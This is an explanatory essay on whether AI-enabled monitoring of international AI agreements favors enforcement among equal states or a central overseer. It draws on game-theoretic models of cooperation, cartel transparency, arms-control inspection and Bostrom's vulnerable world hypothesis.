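# Whether AI-enabled monitoring favors distributed enforcement or a central ruler

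## What monitoring does in enforcement, and what distributed and central mean

AI-enabled monitoring is the use of artificial intelligence to collect and analyze information about what states, companies or people are doing. A program may search satellite images for new data centers, match shipping records against a register of computer chips, or run thousands of tests on another AI system. Researchers have proposed many such tools for checking international limits on AI development, since a state will hesitate to limit its own work if it cannot see whether its rivals are doing the same. The tools could help a group of equals hold one another to an agreement, or help one dominant power enforce its own rules on everyone else.

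Suppose several rival states would all be safer if none trained AI systems above a certain size. Each might do better still by secretly training one while the rest hold back, and each knows that the others face the same temptation. Political scientists often model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that a state also knows far more about its own compliance than its partners do. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, observe that cautious states often settle for shallow treaties, which commit them to roughly what they would have done anyway. A limit that requires states to give something up needs more support than a shallow treaty does.

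The classic remedy is a ruler over the rivals. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," wrote the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes in *Leviathan*. He doubted that people could enforce covenants among themselves, because a crowd in which each person acts on his own judgment will disagree about how to use its strength. He concluded that they should hand all their power to one man or one assembly. Hobbes's arrangement is central because a single will decides, whether it belongs to a king or an assembly.

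John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), accepted part of this. Without a common judge, each person is judge and executioner in his own case, and Locke thought this was a good reason to set up a government. But an absolute ruler is also judge in his own case, and his subjects have nobody to appeal to against him. Locke wrote that people who accept such a ruler for safety guard against polecats and foxes but are content to be "devoured by lions." The same worry applies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's recent case for global policing.

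The alternative is an agreement that its own members enforce. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, define decentralized enforcement as penalties that result from the separate decisions of ordinary agents rather than of police or judges. Their examples include medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California, where legal order apparently existed without a central body that could compel anyone. If they are right about those places, Hobbes was wrong to think such order impossible, though small communities of farmers and miners are quite different from nuclear powers.

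### The four steps of enforcement

Monitoring is collecting and reading information about what a party does. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party follows a stated rule. Enforcement is the whole sequence of detecting a possible violation, attributing it to a party, judging whether it breaks the rule, and penalizing the party.

Detection gets most of the attention, and it already got too much in 1960. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), a RAND Corporation study by the American strategist Fred Iklé, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who does not also fear the consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that a violator gains 4 from a violation and loses 10 if punished. If the other parties detect half of all violations and punish half of those they detect, the violator's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, so cheating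 is worthwhile. If better sensors catch nine violations in ten, the expected loss rises to 4.5, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But if the others punish only one detected violation in five, the expected loss is just 2 even with perfect detection, so cheating is still worthwhile.

The size of the penalty matters too. If injured states merely restore the military balance that would have existed without the agreement, Iklé thought the cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even" (recounted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

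Each of the four steps can be in many hands or in one.

| Step | What it has to settle | Distributed form | Central form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Has something happened that the rule may forbid? | Each state watches the others; victims raise the alarm | One agency inspects everybody |
| Attributing | Who did it? | States compare their own evidence | One registry or laboratory names the responsible party |
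| Judging | Does it break the rule? | Each state decides for itself, or the members vote | One court or agency decides for all |
| Punishing | What does the violator lose, and who takes it away? | Members separately cut trade or drop their own restraint | One actor compels |

Whether one step of enforcement is distributed or central does not determine whether the next is. For detection, Koremenos and Raustiala distinguish "police patrols," in which a central authority searches regularly for violations, from "fire alarms," which private parties set off when they notice one. States can also look for violations through national technical means, their own satellites and other remote sensors that work without entering another state's territory. None of these methods determines who punishes. The United States Congress relies partly on citizens and interest groups to notice when a government agency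 departs from the law, so detection is distributed but the remedy is central. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants centrally, but it does not decide the penalties. Dai notes in a footnote that who can collect information and who can use it to change behavior are different issues.

Hadfield and Weingast model central judgment with distributed punishment. A seller cheats one of two buyers. A boycott by the injured buyer alone costs the seller too little to deter cheating, so both must boycott, and neither wants to boycott alone. Both see exactly what the seller did, but they may disagree about whether it was wrong because each reads contracts in its own way. An outside institution with no power to punish solves this problem by classifying the act in a way both accept.

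Distributed enforcement, or peer enforcement, means here that several parties of comparable standing detect, judge and punish violations, and that none can do so alone against the rest. A central overseer is a single actor that monitors, judges and punishes everyone else, and that the others cannot effectively punish. Many arrangements fall between the two. A joint agency with inspectors and a laboratory centralizes detection, but it is not a central overseer if its members can overrule it, replace its staff and respond to its abuses.

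### Five states and one satellite image

Five invented states, A to E, are roughly equal in strength. They have agreed that none will use more than a set amount of compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialized AI chips, on a single training run. A satellite then photographs a modest building in E with a row of tall cooling towers beside it, which is unusual for a building that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites US figures in which only 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The building may well hold some 10,000 advanced AI chips, but the image cannot show what the chips are doing.

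In one version of the story, only A receives the image, which makes it a private signal, meaning evidence that only one party sees. A can accuse E, but B, C and D have to take A's word, and A has reasons to exaggerate or to withhold its best evidence to hide how good its satellites are. A could also stay silent in public and use the image to extract a concession from E. Roberts writes that many American allies regard the United States as unreliable in reporting violations. He adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing. If A needs the others' help to punish E, the accusation may not lead to punishment. If A were strong enough to punish E alone, the private image would move the group somewhat closer to having a central overseer.

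Now suppose all five states receive the image together. It becomes a shared signal, meaning evidence that all parties see and know the others see. If each state got the same picture in secret, all five would know about the building, but B still could not count on C's support, because B would not know that C knew. With a shared signal, B need not trust A, and C cannot claim ignorance. The states still face the same problem as Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers, who also saw everything. C may interpret the building as a permitted research center, especially if C sells E its electrical equipment.

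In the last version, the image goes to a joint agency, and whether enforcement is distributed or central depends on the agency's powers. It might pass the image to all five states with a finding attached, which gives them a shared signal and a common judgment but leaves the punishing to them. It might keep the image and announce only a verdict, so that the five must trust whoever staffs the agency. Or it might control the chips directly. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give its technical body some of this control. The body would measure the power, heat and network traffic of AI chips, and could restrict the connections between them to distinguish running existing AI services from training new ones. An agency that could also switch off a member's chips, and that no member could resist or remove,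 would be a central overseer.

### What AI makes cheaper

Three kinds of monitoring recur in proposals for AI agreements.

A state can take satellite images without the other side's permission and search them for the outward signs of a data center, above all its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one automated classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power drawn by 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed every one below that size.

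Chip tracking follows each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered building. It looks feasible because very few firms make the chips and their essential parts, but it does not by itself find chips already in circulation when tracking began.

AI auditors test an AI system, or examine the records of how its developer built it, to check claims about what the system can do and which rules the developer followed. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), developers generally give outside evaluators only "black box" access. This lets evaluators question the system and read its answers, but not inspect its training data or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

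In all three, AI can reduce the work of analysis. It can sort millions of images, compare customs filings with factory records, and write and run tests faster than a human team. This helps where analysts' time was the bottleneck.

Smaller AI facilities are harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten find that at 1,000 H100 equivalents, a facility's cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. They leave open whether new combinations of methods could do better. Small facilities may also come to matter more. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), progress in distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, may let clusters too small to matter on their own carry out a large run together.

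Monitoring also requires access, and the party under inspection controls much of it. Better software does not get an auditor through a locked door or into model weights that a company will not share. Even full access would leave some questions open. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced systems inadequate for reliable verification.

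Judgment and willingness to punish also remain hard to secure. An AI system could draft a ruling that E's building breaks the agreement, but the ruling helps only if the other states accept it, and accepting it commits them to a burdensome response. Legal rights do not remove this difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for "challenge inspections" but that no state had ever carried one through. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis covers technical feasibility and leaves out who operates the regime, how it settles disputes and what response follows detection.

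### Advantage and control

Two questions about monitoring are easily confused. The first is whether cheaper monitoring improves peer enforcement more than it improves enforcement by a central overseer. The second is whether whoever owns the monitoring infrastructure thereby gains power over everyone else. That infrastructure consists of the sensors, chips, networks, software, data stores and staff that monitoring depends on.

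Simple reasoning suggests that AI-enabled monitoring could favor either distributed or central enforcement. If each of the five states watches the other four separately, they have 20 watching jobs between them, while an outside agency would have 5. The agency saves 150 if each job costs 10, but only 15 if each costs 1. Cheaper monitoring therefore weakens one of the main reasons for having a central enforcer, and states that pool their images can also get down to 5 jobs without an overseer. But better detection deters violations more when the enforcer is more likely to punish them. For the violator who faces a penalty of 10, raising detection from five in ten to nine in ten adds 4 to the expected loss under an overseer who punishes every detected violation, but only 2 under equals who punish half of them. Equals can close that gap only if monitoring also makes them more willing to punish,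 which a shared signal might do but a private one probably would not.

The evidence would favor distributed enforcement if better or more public information improved compliance more among equals than under a single enforcer with the same information. It would favor the center if equals saw more but did no more about it, or if new sensors reduced violations only where an authority was ready to act. A study of only one arrangement can show that monitoring helps that arrangement, but not that it helps it more than the other.

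Monitoring could favor distributed enforcement and still leave one state in control. Shared images might help the five states far more than they would help an overseer, but if every image comes from A's satellites, A can end the arrangement by closing the feed. A could also doctor the images. Hardware raises a similar fear. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that states would need to audit verification equipment jointly before they could be confident that it contained no secret "backdoors."

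Evidence that control centralizes power would be cases where an owner of satellites, networks or chip supply withheld data, altered it or cut others off, and the others had no good substitute. Cases where the others put up their own sensors, changed suppliers or had an effective veto would be evidence against it. The absence of such cases is harder to interpret, because the others may have given way before the owner had to act.

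## Formal models of enforcement by equals and by a specialist

Economists study enforcement among equals with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to each other's past choices. The risk of losing the others' cooperation later may be enough to keep everyone honest without a police force, but only if somebody notices the cheating.

### When cheating does not pay

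Suppose a member of an agreement can gain g by cheating once. The other members detect the cheating with probability p. If they do, they stop cooperating with the cheater, which costs it v in every later period. People and states usually care less about later losses than about present gains, so let a loss one period ahead count for a fraction δ of its face value, a loss two periods ahead for δ², and so on. The whole stream of losses comes to

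δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1−δ),

and the member complies if

g ≤ pδv/(1−δ).

With g = 3, v = 1 and δ = 0.9, a member that permanently loses the others' cooperation loses 9, so p must be at least 1/3 to deter it. A very patient member with δ = 0.99 would lose 99, so a detection chance of about 3% is enough. An impatient member with δ = 0.7 would lose only about 2.3, which is less than the gain of 3, so even perfect detection would not deter it.

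A ruler who fines the cheater F deters cheating if the expected fine, pF, is at least the gain from cheating, g. A fine of 9 also requires p to be at least 1/3. The probability of detection, p, enters the conditions for peers and for the ruler in the same way, so a better sensor by itself favors neither. The ruler has an advantage over peers when cheaters are impatient, because an immediate fine hurts them however little they care about the future.

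False alarms upset this balance. Suppose the sensors also report a violation in 5% of the periods in which nobody cheated, and that any report, true or false, ends cooperation among the peers for good. A member that complies now runs a 5% risk of losing cooperation anyway, so only the difference between p and 5% deters it. Cooperation is also worth less, since it probably will not last, and the loss from a breakdown shrinks from 9 to about 6.2. The peers therefore need p to be at least 3/6.2 + 0.05, or about 53%. A ruler who fines 9 and then lets everyone carry on needs only 38%. On these numbers, a sensor that eliminated false alarms would lower the bar by 20 points for the peers and by 5 for the ruler. The peers could also protect themselves with shorter punishments, but these deter less. (Experimenters have tested how people punish on noisy information in the laboratory.)

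### Getting several peers to respond

The basic condition treats "the other members" as one body that sees a violation and reacts, but real peers may each see something different. The hypothetical figures below compare five peers, each with an independent private signal, to a lone overseer who has one signal of the same quality.

| Chance that each observer detects the breach | Lone overseer responds | Five peers respond if all must see it | Five peers respond if any three suffice |
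|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If all five peers must see the breach before they act, the chance of a joint response is p⁵. Raising p from 90% to 99% then increases that chance by 36 percentage points, compared with nine for a lone overseer. The peers' larger gain depends entirely on the requirement of unanimity. If any three of the five are enough, the peers already respond 99% of the time at p = 90%, so better monitoring can hardly help them.

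The same rule determines how good the sensors have to be. To reach the one-third chance of punishment in the earlier example, each peer must detect 80% of breaches under unanimity but only about 41% under the three-of-five rule. Letting any single peer trigger the punishment would lower the requirement further but cause many more false alarms. If each sensor gives a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one of five does so 23% of the time, and three or more do so about 0.1% of the time.

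The peers do well under the three-of-five rule because they have five independent observations of the same event. An overseer who owned five sensors could apply the same rule. Five states' sensors also would not be fully independent, because if one satellite cannot recognize a building, the others probably can't either.

If the peers instead receive one shared signal, they all see the breach or all miss it, so the chance of a joint response is simply p. At p = 90%, sharing one signal raises the chance of a unanimous response from 59% to 90% without a better sensor. Once the peers share a signal, a better sensor helps them exactly as much as it helps the overseer. On this arithmetic, AI tools would help equals most where they currently hold separate evidence and insist on unanimity. This assumes that a peer who sees a breach will act on it, but states often do not.

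### The cost of watching one another

If each state watches every other state separately, the 20 watching jobs among five states become 90 among ten, while a pooled system needs only ten. If watching one state costs $10 million a year, separate watching costs $900 million in total and pooling costs $100 million. If AI reduces the price to $100,000, the totals fall to $9 million and $1 million. The ratio is still nine to one, but each state's bill for separate watching falls from $90 million to $900,000, which even a small government could pay. Pooling would still cost less, but states could afford to do their own monitoring as a check on the pool.

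A group can keep records centrally without punishing centrally. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, gives the example of the online marketplace eBay, where buyers and sellers rarely meet twice. A cheated buyer can leave a bad rating on a central record, and other buyers who read it punish the seller by shopping elsewhere.

Such a record is only as reliable as the reports in it. When eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other, buyers had reason to fear revenge for a bad rating. Researchers found that in 2006 and 2007 sellers disproportionately rated buyers shortly after buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay switched to a system that rates only sellers. States would have a similar fear of revenge if they reported a powerful neighbor. Much also depends on who keeps the record, since eBay could change the rules for everyone.

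### Signals that everybody sees

Theorists call monitoring public when every player receives the same signal, and private otherwise. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that, under public monitoring, a more precise signal can never reduce the best outcome the players can sustain, provided they act only on public information. Players who receive a more precise signal could always agree to blur it and act as they did before, so the extra precision cannot hurt them, though it may not help them.

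In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed that players who see only noisy public signals can still sustain nearly any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it. The players must be sufficiently patient, and the signals must distinguish one player's deviation from another's. The second condition corresponds to the attribution step. If a sensor reveals a forbidden training run somewhere among five states, but not in which one, the states can only punish all five or none.

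Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) prove that players will behave roughly as if they were playing the game once if they see only signals that barely change when one player changes its behavior. They argue that many ways of monitoring a large group naturally produce such signals. Total world chip sales, for example, would barely change if one company among thousands broke a rule. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) reach a similar conclusion, that cooperation is impossible if the information that monitoring yields per player is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future.

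Even good information may not be enough to sustain cooperation if some players never cooperate. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that the possibility of such players makes cooperation impossible in large groups of anonymous strangers, and that making identities visible does not help much once the group is large enough. Splitting into smaller groups can help, but it reduces trade between the groups. These limits apply to groups much larger than five or even ten states. An agreement that relied on thousands of companies to police one another would have to account for them, and it would need records that identify each company.

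### When more information helps the cheater

Kandori's argument fails when players can use information privately, because nobody can force a player to ignore details that it alone has seen. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, show that better information can then weaken cooperation. They study cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Cartels have to police themselves because no court will enforce an illegal agreement. In the model, each firm agrees to sell only in its home market, and cheating means entering another firm's market.

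More information makes cheating easier to detect and helps the cartel adjust its prices to current conditions, but it also helps a cheater choose the most profitable moment and price. Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem removes the first two effects by assuming that a firm always notices when a rival enters its home market and needs no data about foreign markets to set its own price. Further information is then useful only for cheating, so the firms must be more patient to sustain the cartel when they see more.

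For example, suppose a rival's market is worth 6 to an intruder in a good season and 2 in a bad one, the two are equally likely, and intruding forfeits future cooperation worth 4.5. A firm that cannot tell the seasons apart expects to gain only 4 by intruding, so it stays out. If it can see its rival's sales figures, it waits for a good season and takes 6.

Several real cartels tried to limit what their members saw. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so they all learned the total but not any rival's figure. Members of the plasterboard, copper plumbing tube and low-density polyethylene cartels reported to a trusted intermediary, which returned only aggregate figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky offer their theory as one possible explanation for these practices. The intermediaries held every member's data, but in the model they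 have no power to punish.

It is unclear how far the result applies to agreements between states, because the theorem assumes perfect detection, which an agreement on AI would lack. When Sugaya and Wolitzky relax that assumption in an example, an intermediate level of transparency works best, since cheaters are too hard to catch with very little information and too well informed with a great deal. They also construct a case in which transparency hurts even though market conditions never change, but their proof covers only values of δ between 0.148 and 0.149. Transparency can therefore do harm, but the harm need not be large, and where hidden violations are the main problem, the benefit of catching them probably outweighs it.

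What states share still matters, because a report that E has exceeded its limit helps the others punish E, while a map of the places that no state's sensors cover helps whoever wants to cheat next. One solution is to let an intermediary decide what to disclose. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, analyze a pricing algorithm that observes market conditions and reveals them selectively to competing firms. They assume that the intermediary aims to maximize the firms' joint profit, but states would have no guarantee that an agency with the same discretion would serve their joint interest.

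### Inspection that exposes secrets

Information can also endanger the party that gives it up. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two rival states. The first could arm secretly, and the second could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. Both would save money by agreeing that the first will not arm. The first state can open itself to inspection or remain closed, in which case its rival relies on spies and satellites.

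Arming costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ. The state will keep to the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where S is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, and G is how much better off the state would be newly armed than caught and punished. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the rival detects the attempt or because the new weapons become obvious once they exist. The faster and more reliably arming works, the higher τ has to be.

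This sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the need for security sets a maximum. Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the agreement needs a detection rate of 60% but inspection becomes too dangerous above 50%, no level of inspection satisfies both states, although both would like an agreement. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

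They find this trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though, by their account, it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. The office that had concealed the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal how low some of its stocks had fallen. Limits on large warships needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a battleship under construction.

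The documents they cite are good evidence that governments worried about the trade-off. Their claim that the Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off is much harder to support, especially as Iraq planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended. They also note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from this how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

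Better remote sensing can avoid the trade-off by improving detection without on-site inspections, and Coe and Vaynman list it among the developments that should make arms control easier. The largest data centers resemble battleships in that they can be monitored from a distance. Smaller ones are closer to the aircraft factories of the 1930s, which could switch from civilian to military production and which the interwar powers never managed to limit. The model assumes that improvements in a rival's satellites don't change how a state would fare in a war, but an image that locates a data center also helps the rival target it.

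The model has two states and no ruler, so it does not directly compare equals with an overseer. (In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and get the same main results.) Still, the model suggests that an overseer with enough force can carry out inspections without the consent that equals need from one another. Using force this way may require a war. The United States was far stronger than Iraq but did not get the access it wanted until it invaded.

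Rivals might instead admit a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether each state has complied. Engineers are trying to do something similar with devices that hide secrets from inspectors. But each rival must trust that the third party will report violations honestly and that the other rival has not infiltrated it.

### Specialists and who disciplines them

The models so far assume that the punisher is willing to punish. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) assume instead that punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so the punisher needs an incentive to do it. They ask when a group should assign the job to a specialist.

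Their simplest version has k + 1 members. Each member contributes an amount x at its own expense, and each of the others receives a benefit f(x) from it. Without an enforcer, the most effective threat is that everyone stops contributing forever if anyone fails to contribute. The largest contribution that this threat can sustain satisfies

x = δkf(x).

The group can also excuse one member from contributing and make it the enforcer. Spending y on punishment inflicts harm h(y) on a cheater. The enforcer punishes once, as hard as it is willing to, and everyone goes back to contributing in the next period. If the enforcer fails to punish, all contributions stop for good. Under this arrangement

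x = h(y) and y = δkf(x)/(1−δ).

In the first equation, a cheater saves x and suffers h(y). In the second, an enforcer who shirks saves y and loses the benefit of k members' contributions in every later period. Because an enforcer who punishes gives up y once and keeps those benefits in every later period, patience considerably strengthens its motive to punish.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if the other members also stop cooperating when someone cheats, the enforcer may punish the cheater less. Punishing takes effort, and the enforcer does it only because it expects cooperation to continue afterwards. If the others withdraw their cooperation, the enforcer has less to gain from punishing. When a unit of effort spent on punishing always does at least a unit of harm, the deterrence lost this way is at least as great as the deterrence that withdrawal adds, so the group does best to leave the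 punishment of ordinary members entirely to the enforcer. When punishing is less effective, a mixture of both threats works better, and when it is very ineffective, the group can manage about as well with no enforcer at all.

A member who becomes a specialist enforcer stops contributing anything else, and this loss can outweigh the extra cooperation that enforcement brings. For illustration, take five members who care little about the future (δ = 0.1), and suppose a contribution of x gives each of the others a benefit of √x. Without an enforcer, each member contributes 0.16 and the group's total net benefit is 7.2 per period. With an enforcer who does one unit of harm per unit of effort, the remaining four contribute slightly more, 0.20 each, but the total falls to 6.3. If each unit of effort does four units of harm, the four contribute about 3.2 each and the total rises to 15.8. More generally,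 Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that an enforcer can raise cooperation if the members are patient, the group is large or the means of punishing are effective.

Specialists also make the system less fragile. Under pure community enforcement, a single mistake can set off a general collapse of cooperation. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if a member errs and the enforcer then errs too. If each error has a 1% chance, a collapse can start in roughly one period in a hundred under community enforcement, compared with one in ten thousand with an enforcer.

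They point out that letting an enforcer watch more interactions at once is equivalent to giving the enforcer more effective means of punishment, so this kind of improvement in monitoring favors specialists. This result is the closest any of these models comes to a direct answer, and it fits AI that lets one office read a million shipping records. They leave out other improvements in monitoring as too complicated for their analysis. But in the version of the model where members see only part of what happens, community punishment works faster when news of cheating spreads faster. AI that informs everyone at once should therefore help the community too. It should also help the community discipline the enforcer, since members can react only after they learn that the enforcer has failed.

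The specialist in this model works under the threat that everyone else will stop cooperating, and it suffers if they do, so it is not a central overseer. Even when Acemoglu and Wolitzky add a hierarchy in which senior enforcers discipline junior ones, the community still disciplines those at the top. The model therefore supports having a specialist that depends on the people it polices, which is a much weaker conclusion than Hobbes's view that they should hand over all their power.

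The discipline works only if the enforcer lives off the others' cooperation, through taxes for example. An overseer with sufficient resources of its own would have little to lose. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat would also stop an enforcer from robbing the members, but only if robbery is as easy to observe as a failure to punish. An enforcer that owns the sensors could probably make its own abuses harder to observe than anyone else's.

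States also fit the model imperfectly. The model's ordinary members cannot coerce anyone, whereas every state with an army or a large economy can both cooperate and punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that the best arrangements would be more complex if everyone could do both. Their theorems concern the best outcome a group could sustain, which requires all the members to withdraw together when the enforcer misbehaves.

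### Subjects who must act together against a ruler

The political scientist Barry Weingast examined how subjects do this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler governs two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. A ruler can therefore take from one group and share some of the proceeds with the other, so that the victims resist alone and fail.

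Suppose the ruler takes 3 from group A, and resistance costs each group 1. Group A would pay 1 to recover 3. Group B gains nothing today by joining in, so it will do so only if it expects A's help when the ruler targets B. B would then pay 1 to keep 3, a net gain of 2. If B thinks the ruler will try to take 3 from it with probability q in each later period, and δ = 0.9 as before, mutual protection is worth 9 × 2q, or 18q, to B. Joining A costs B 1 today, so B should join if q is at least 1/18, or about 6%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that even a small risk of being targeted is enough for B to join, as long as it is sure that A would help in return.

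That certainty is hard to achieve because the groups may disagree about which acts count as abuse, just as Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers disagreed about what their contracts meant. Weingast's solution is an agreed public limit, such as a clause in a constitution, so that both groups know when to act. Without one, several equilibria (stable patterns in which nobody gains by changing course alone) are possible, and in some the ruler exploits one group indefinitely with the other's support.

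Monitoring the ruler would help most if both groups saw the same evidence that the ruler had crossed the limit. If the ruler controls the sensors, it can publish each group's violations and conceal its own. Weingast's model also gives the ruler no way to detect resistance in advance. A ruler that could read the groups' messages might arrest the organizers in A before B had heard from them, and B would then have little reason to act, even under a perfectly clear constitution.

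## Philosophical arguments for and against a single overseer

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a group appoints an enforcer when this lets it cooperate more. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that civilization might not survive some future invention without strong enforcement.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In it, physicists in the 1930s discover how to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. They could not keep the secret for long, because others would make the same discovery, and no government could confiscate all the glass and batteries. Most people would never use the weapon, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion) would use it whatever the penalty, out of hatred, delusion or even curiosity.

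Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, and they have no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between them. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, mostly self-interested and in a few cases destructive. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

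He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few destructive people can cause mass destruction | The easy nuclear bomb | Policing that stops attacks in advance, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause or risk mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
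| Type-2b | Many people each gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Much worse global warming | Penalties after the fact, and global governance if some states do not cooperate |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated users miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and research before anyone uses it |

In a footnote, Bostrom says that a race to build machine superintelligence could be a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks. The five states with a limit on training runs face much the same problem. For this kind of problem, Bostrom calls for global governance and doubts that closer surveillance of citizens would help. Such surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it could just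 as plausibly worsen conflict between states.

Bostrom's surveillance system, the "High-tech Panopticon," is a response to Type-1 vulnerabilities. A person who is willing to die does not weigh the chance of detection against the penalty, so the police have to stop him before he acts. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year. He does not claim that anyone could build the system for that price today.

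Another footnote describes a less centralized version. The system would anonymize each suspicious recording and send it to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten of them voted to investigate. Citizens would help judge the evidence, but the authorities would still make the arrests.

### What Bostrom's argument requires

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives us a reason to favor stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He explicitly declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. Critics sometimes overstate his claim. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism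 Forum, described his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote," and a reader corrected this in the comments.

Bostrom lists serious objections to surveillance and world government but says little about them because he considers them well known. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure, since a regime that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

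Bostrom writes that effective global governance could rest on either one dominant state or powerful multilateral institutions, so the argument does not require a single ruler. A joint agency that the five states control together could qualify, but it would have to make any member comply, including the strongest, even where vital security interests were at stake.

The argument for a single overseer depends on the premise that equals cannot do this reliably. Bostrom is pessimistic about equals, largely because of the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament, and he estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. He also mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. States had much less to lose by giving up those chemicals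 than nuclear weapons, so the Cold War is probably the better comparison for military uses of AI. But the superpowers failed with the monitoring they had then, so the Cold War doesn't show how equals would do with better monitoring.

The easy bomb is a harder case for distributed enforcement. Each state could police its own territory, but one lax state would endanger everyone. Suppose that each of 193 states has an independent 99% chance of stopping every attack from its territory in a given year. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. To get a 99% chance worldwide, each state would have to be about 99.995% reliable. A world police force would need the same reliability in each territory, but it could impose one standard everywhere. States acting as equals could do that only if they were willing to coerce the lax ones.

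### Extreme scenarios on both sides

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias. He objected that if Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance in strange future scenarios, someone should also look there for new harms. He also doubted that technology is already making small groups more dangerous, because he had never seen data showing such a trend. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal.

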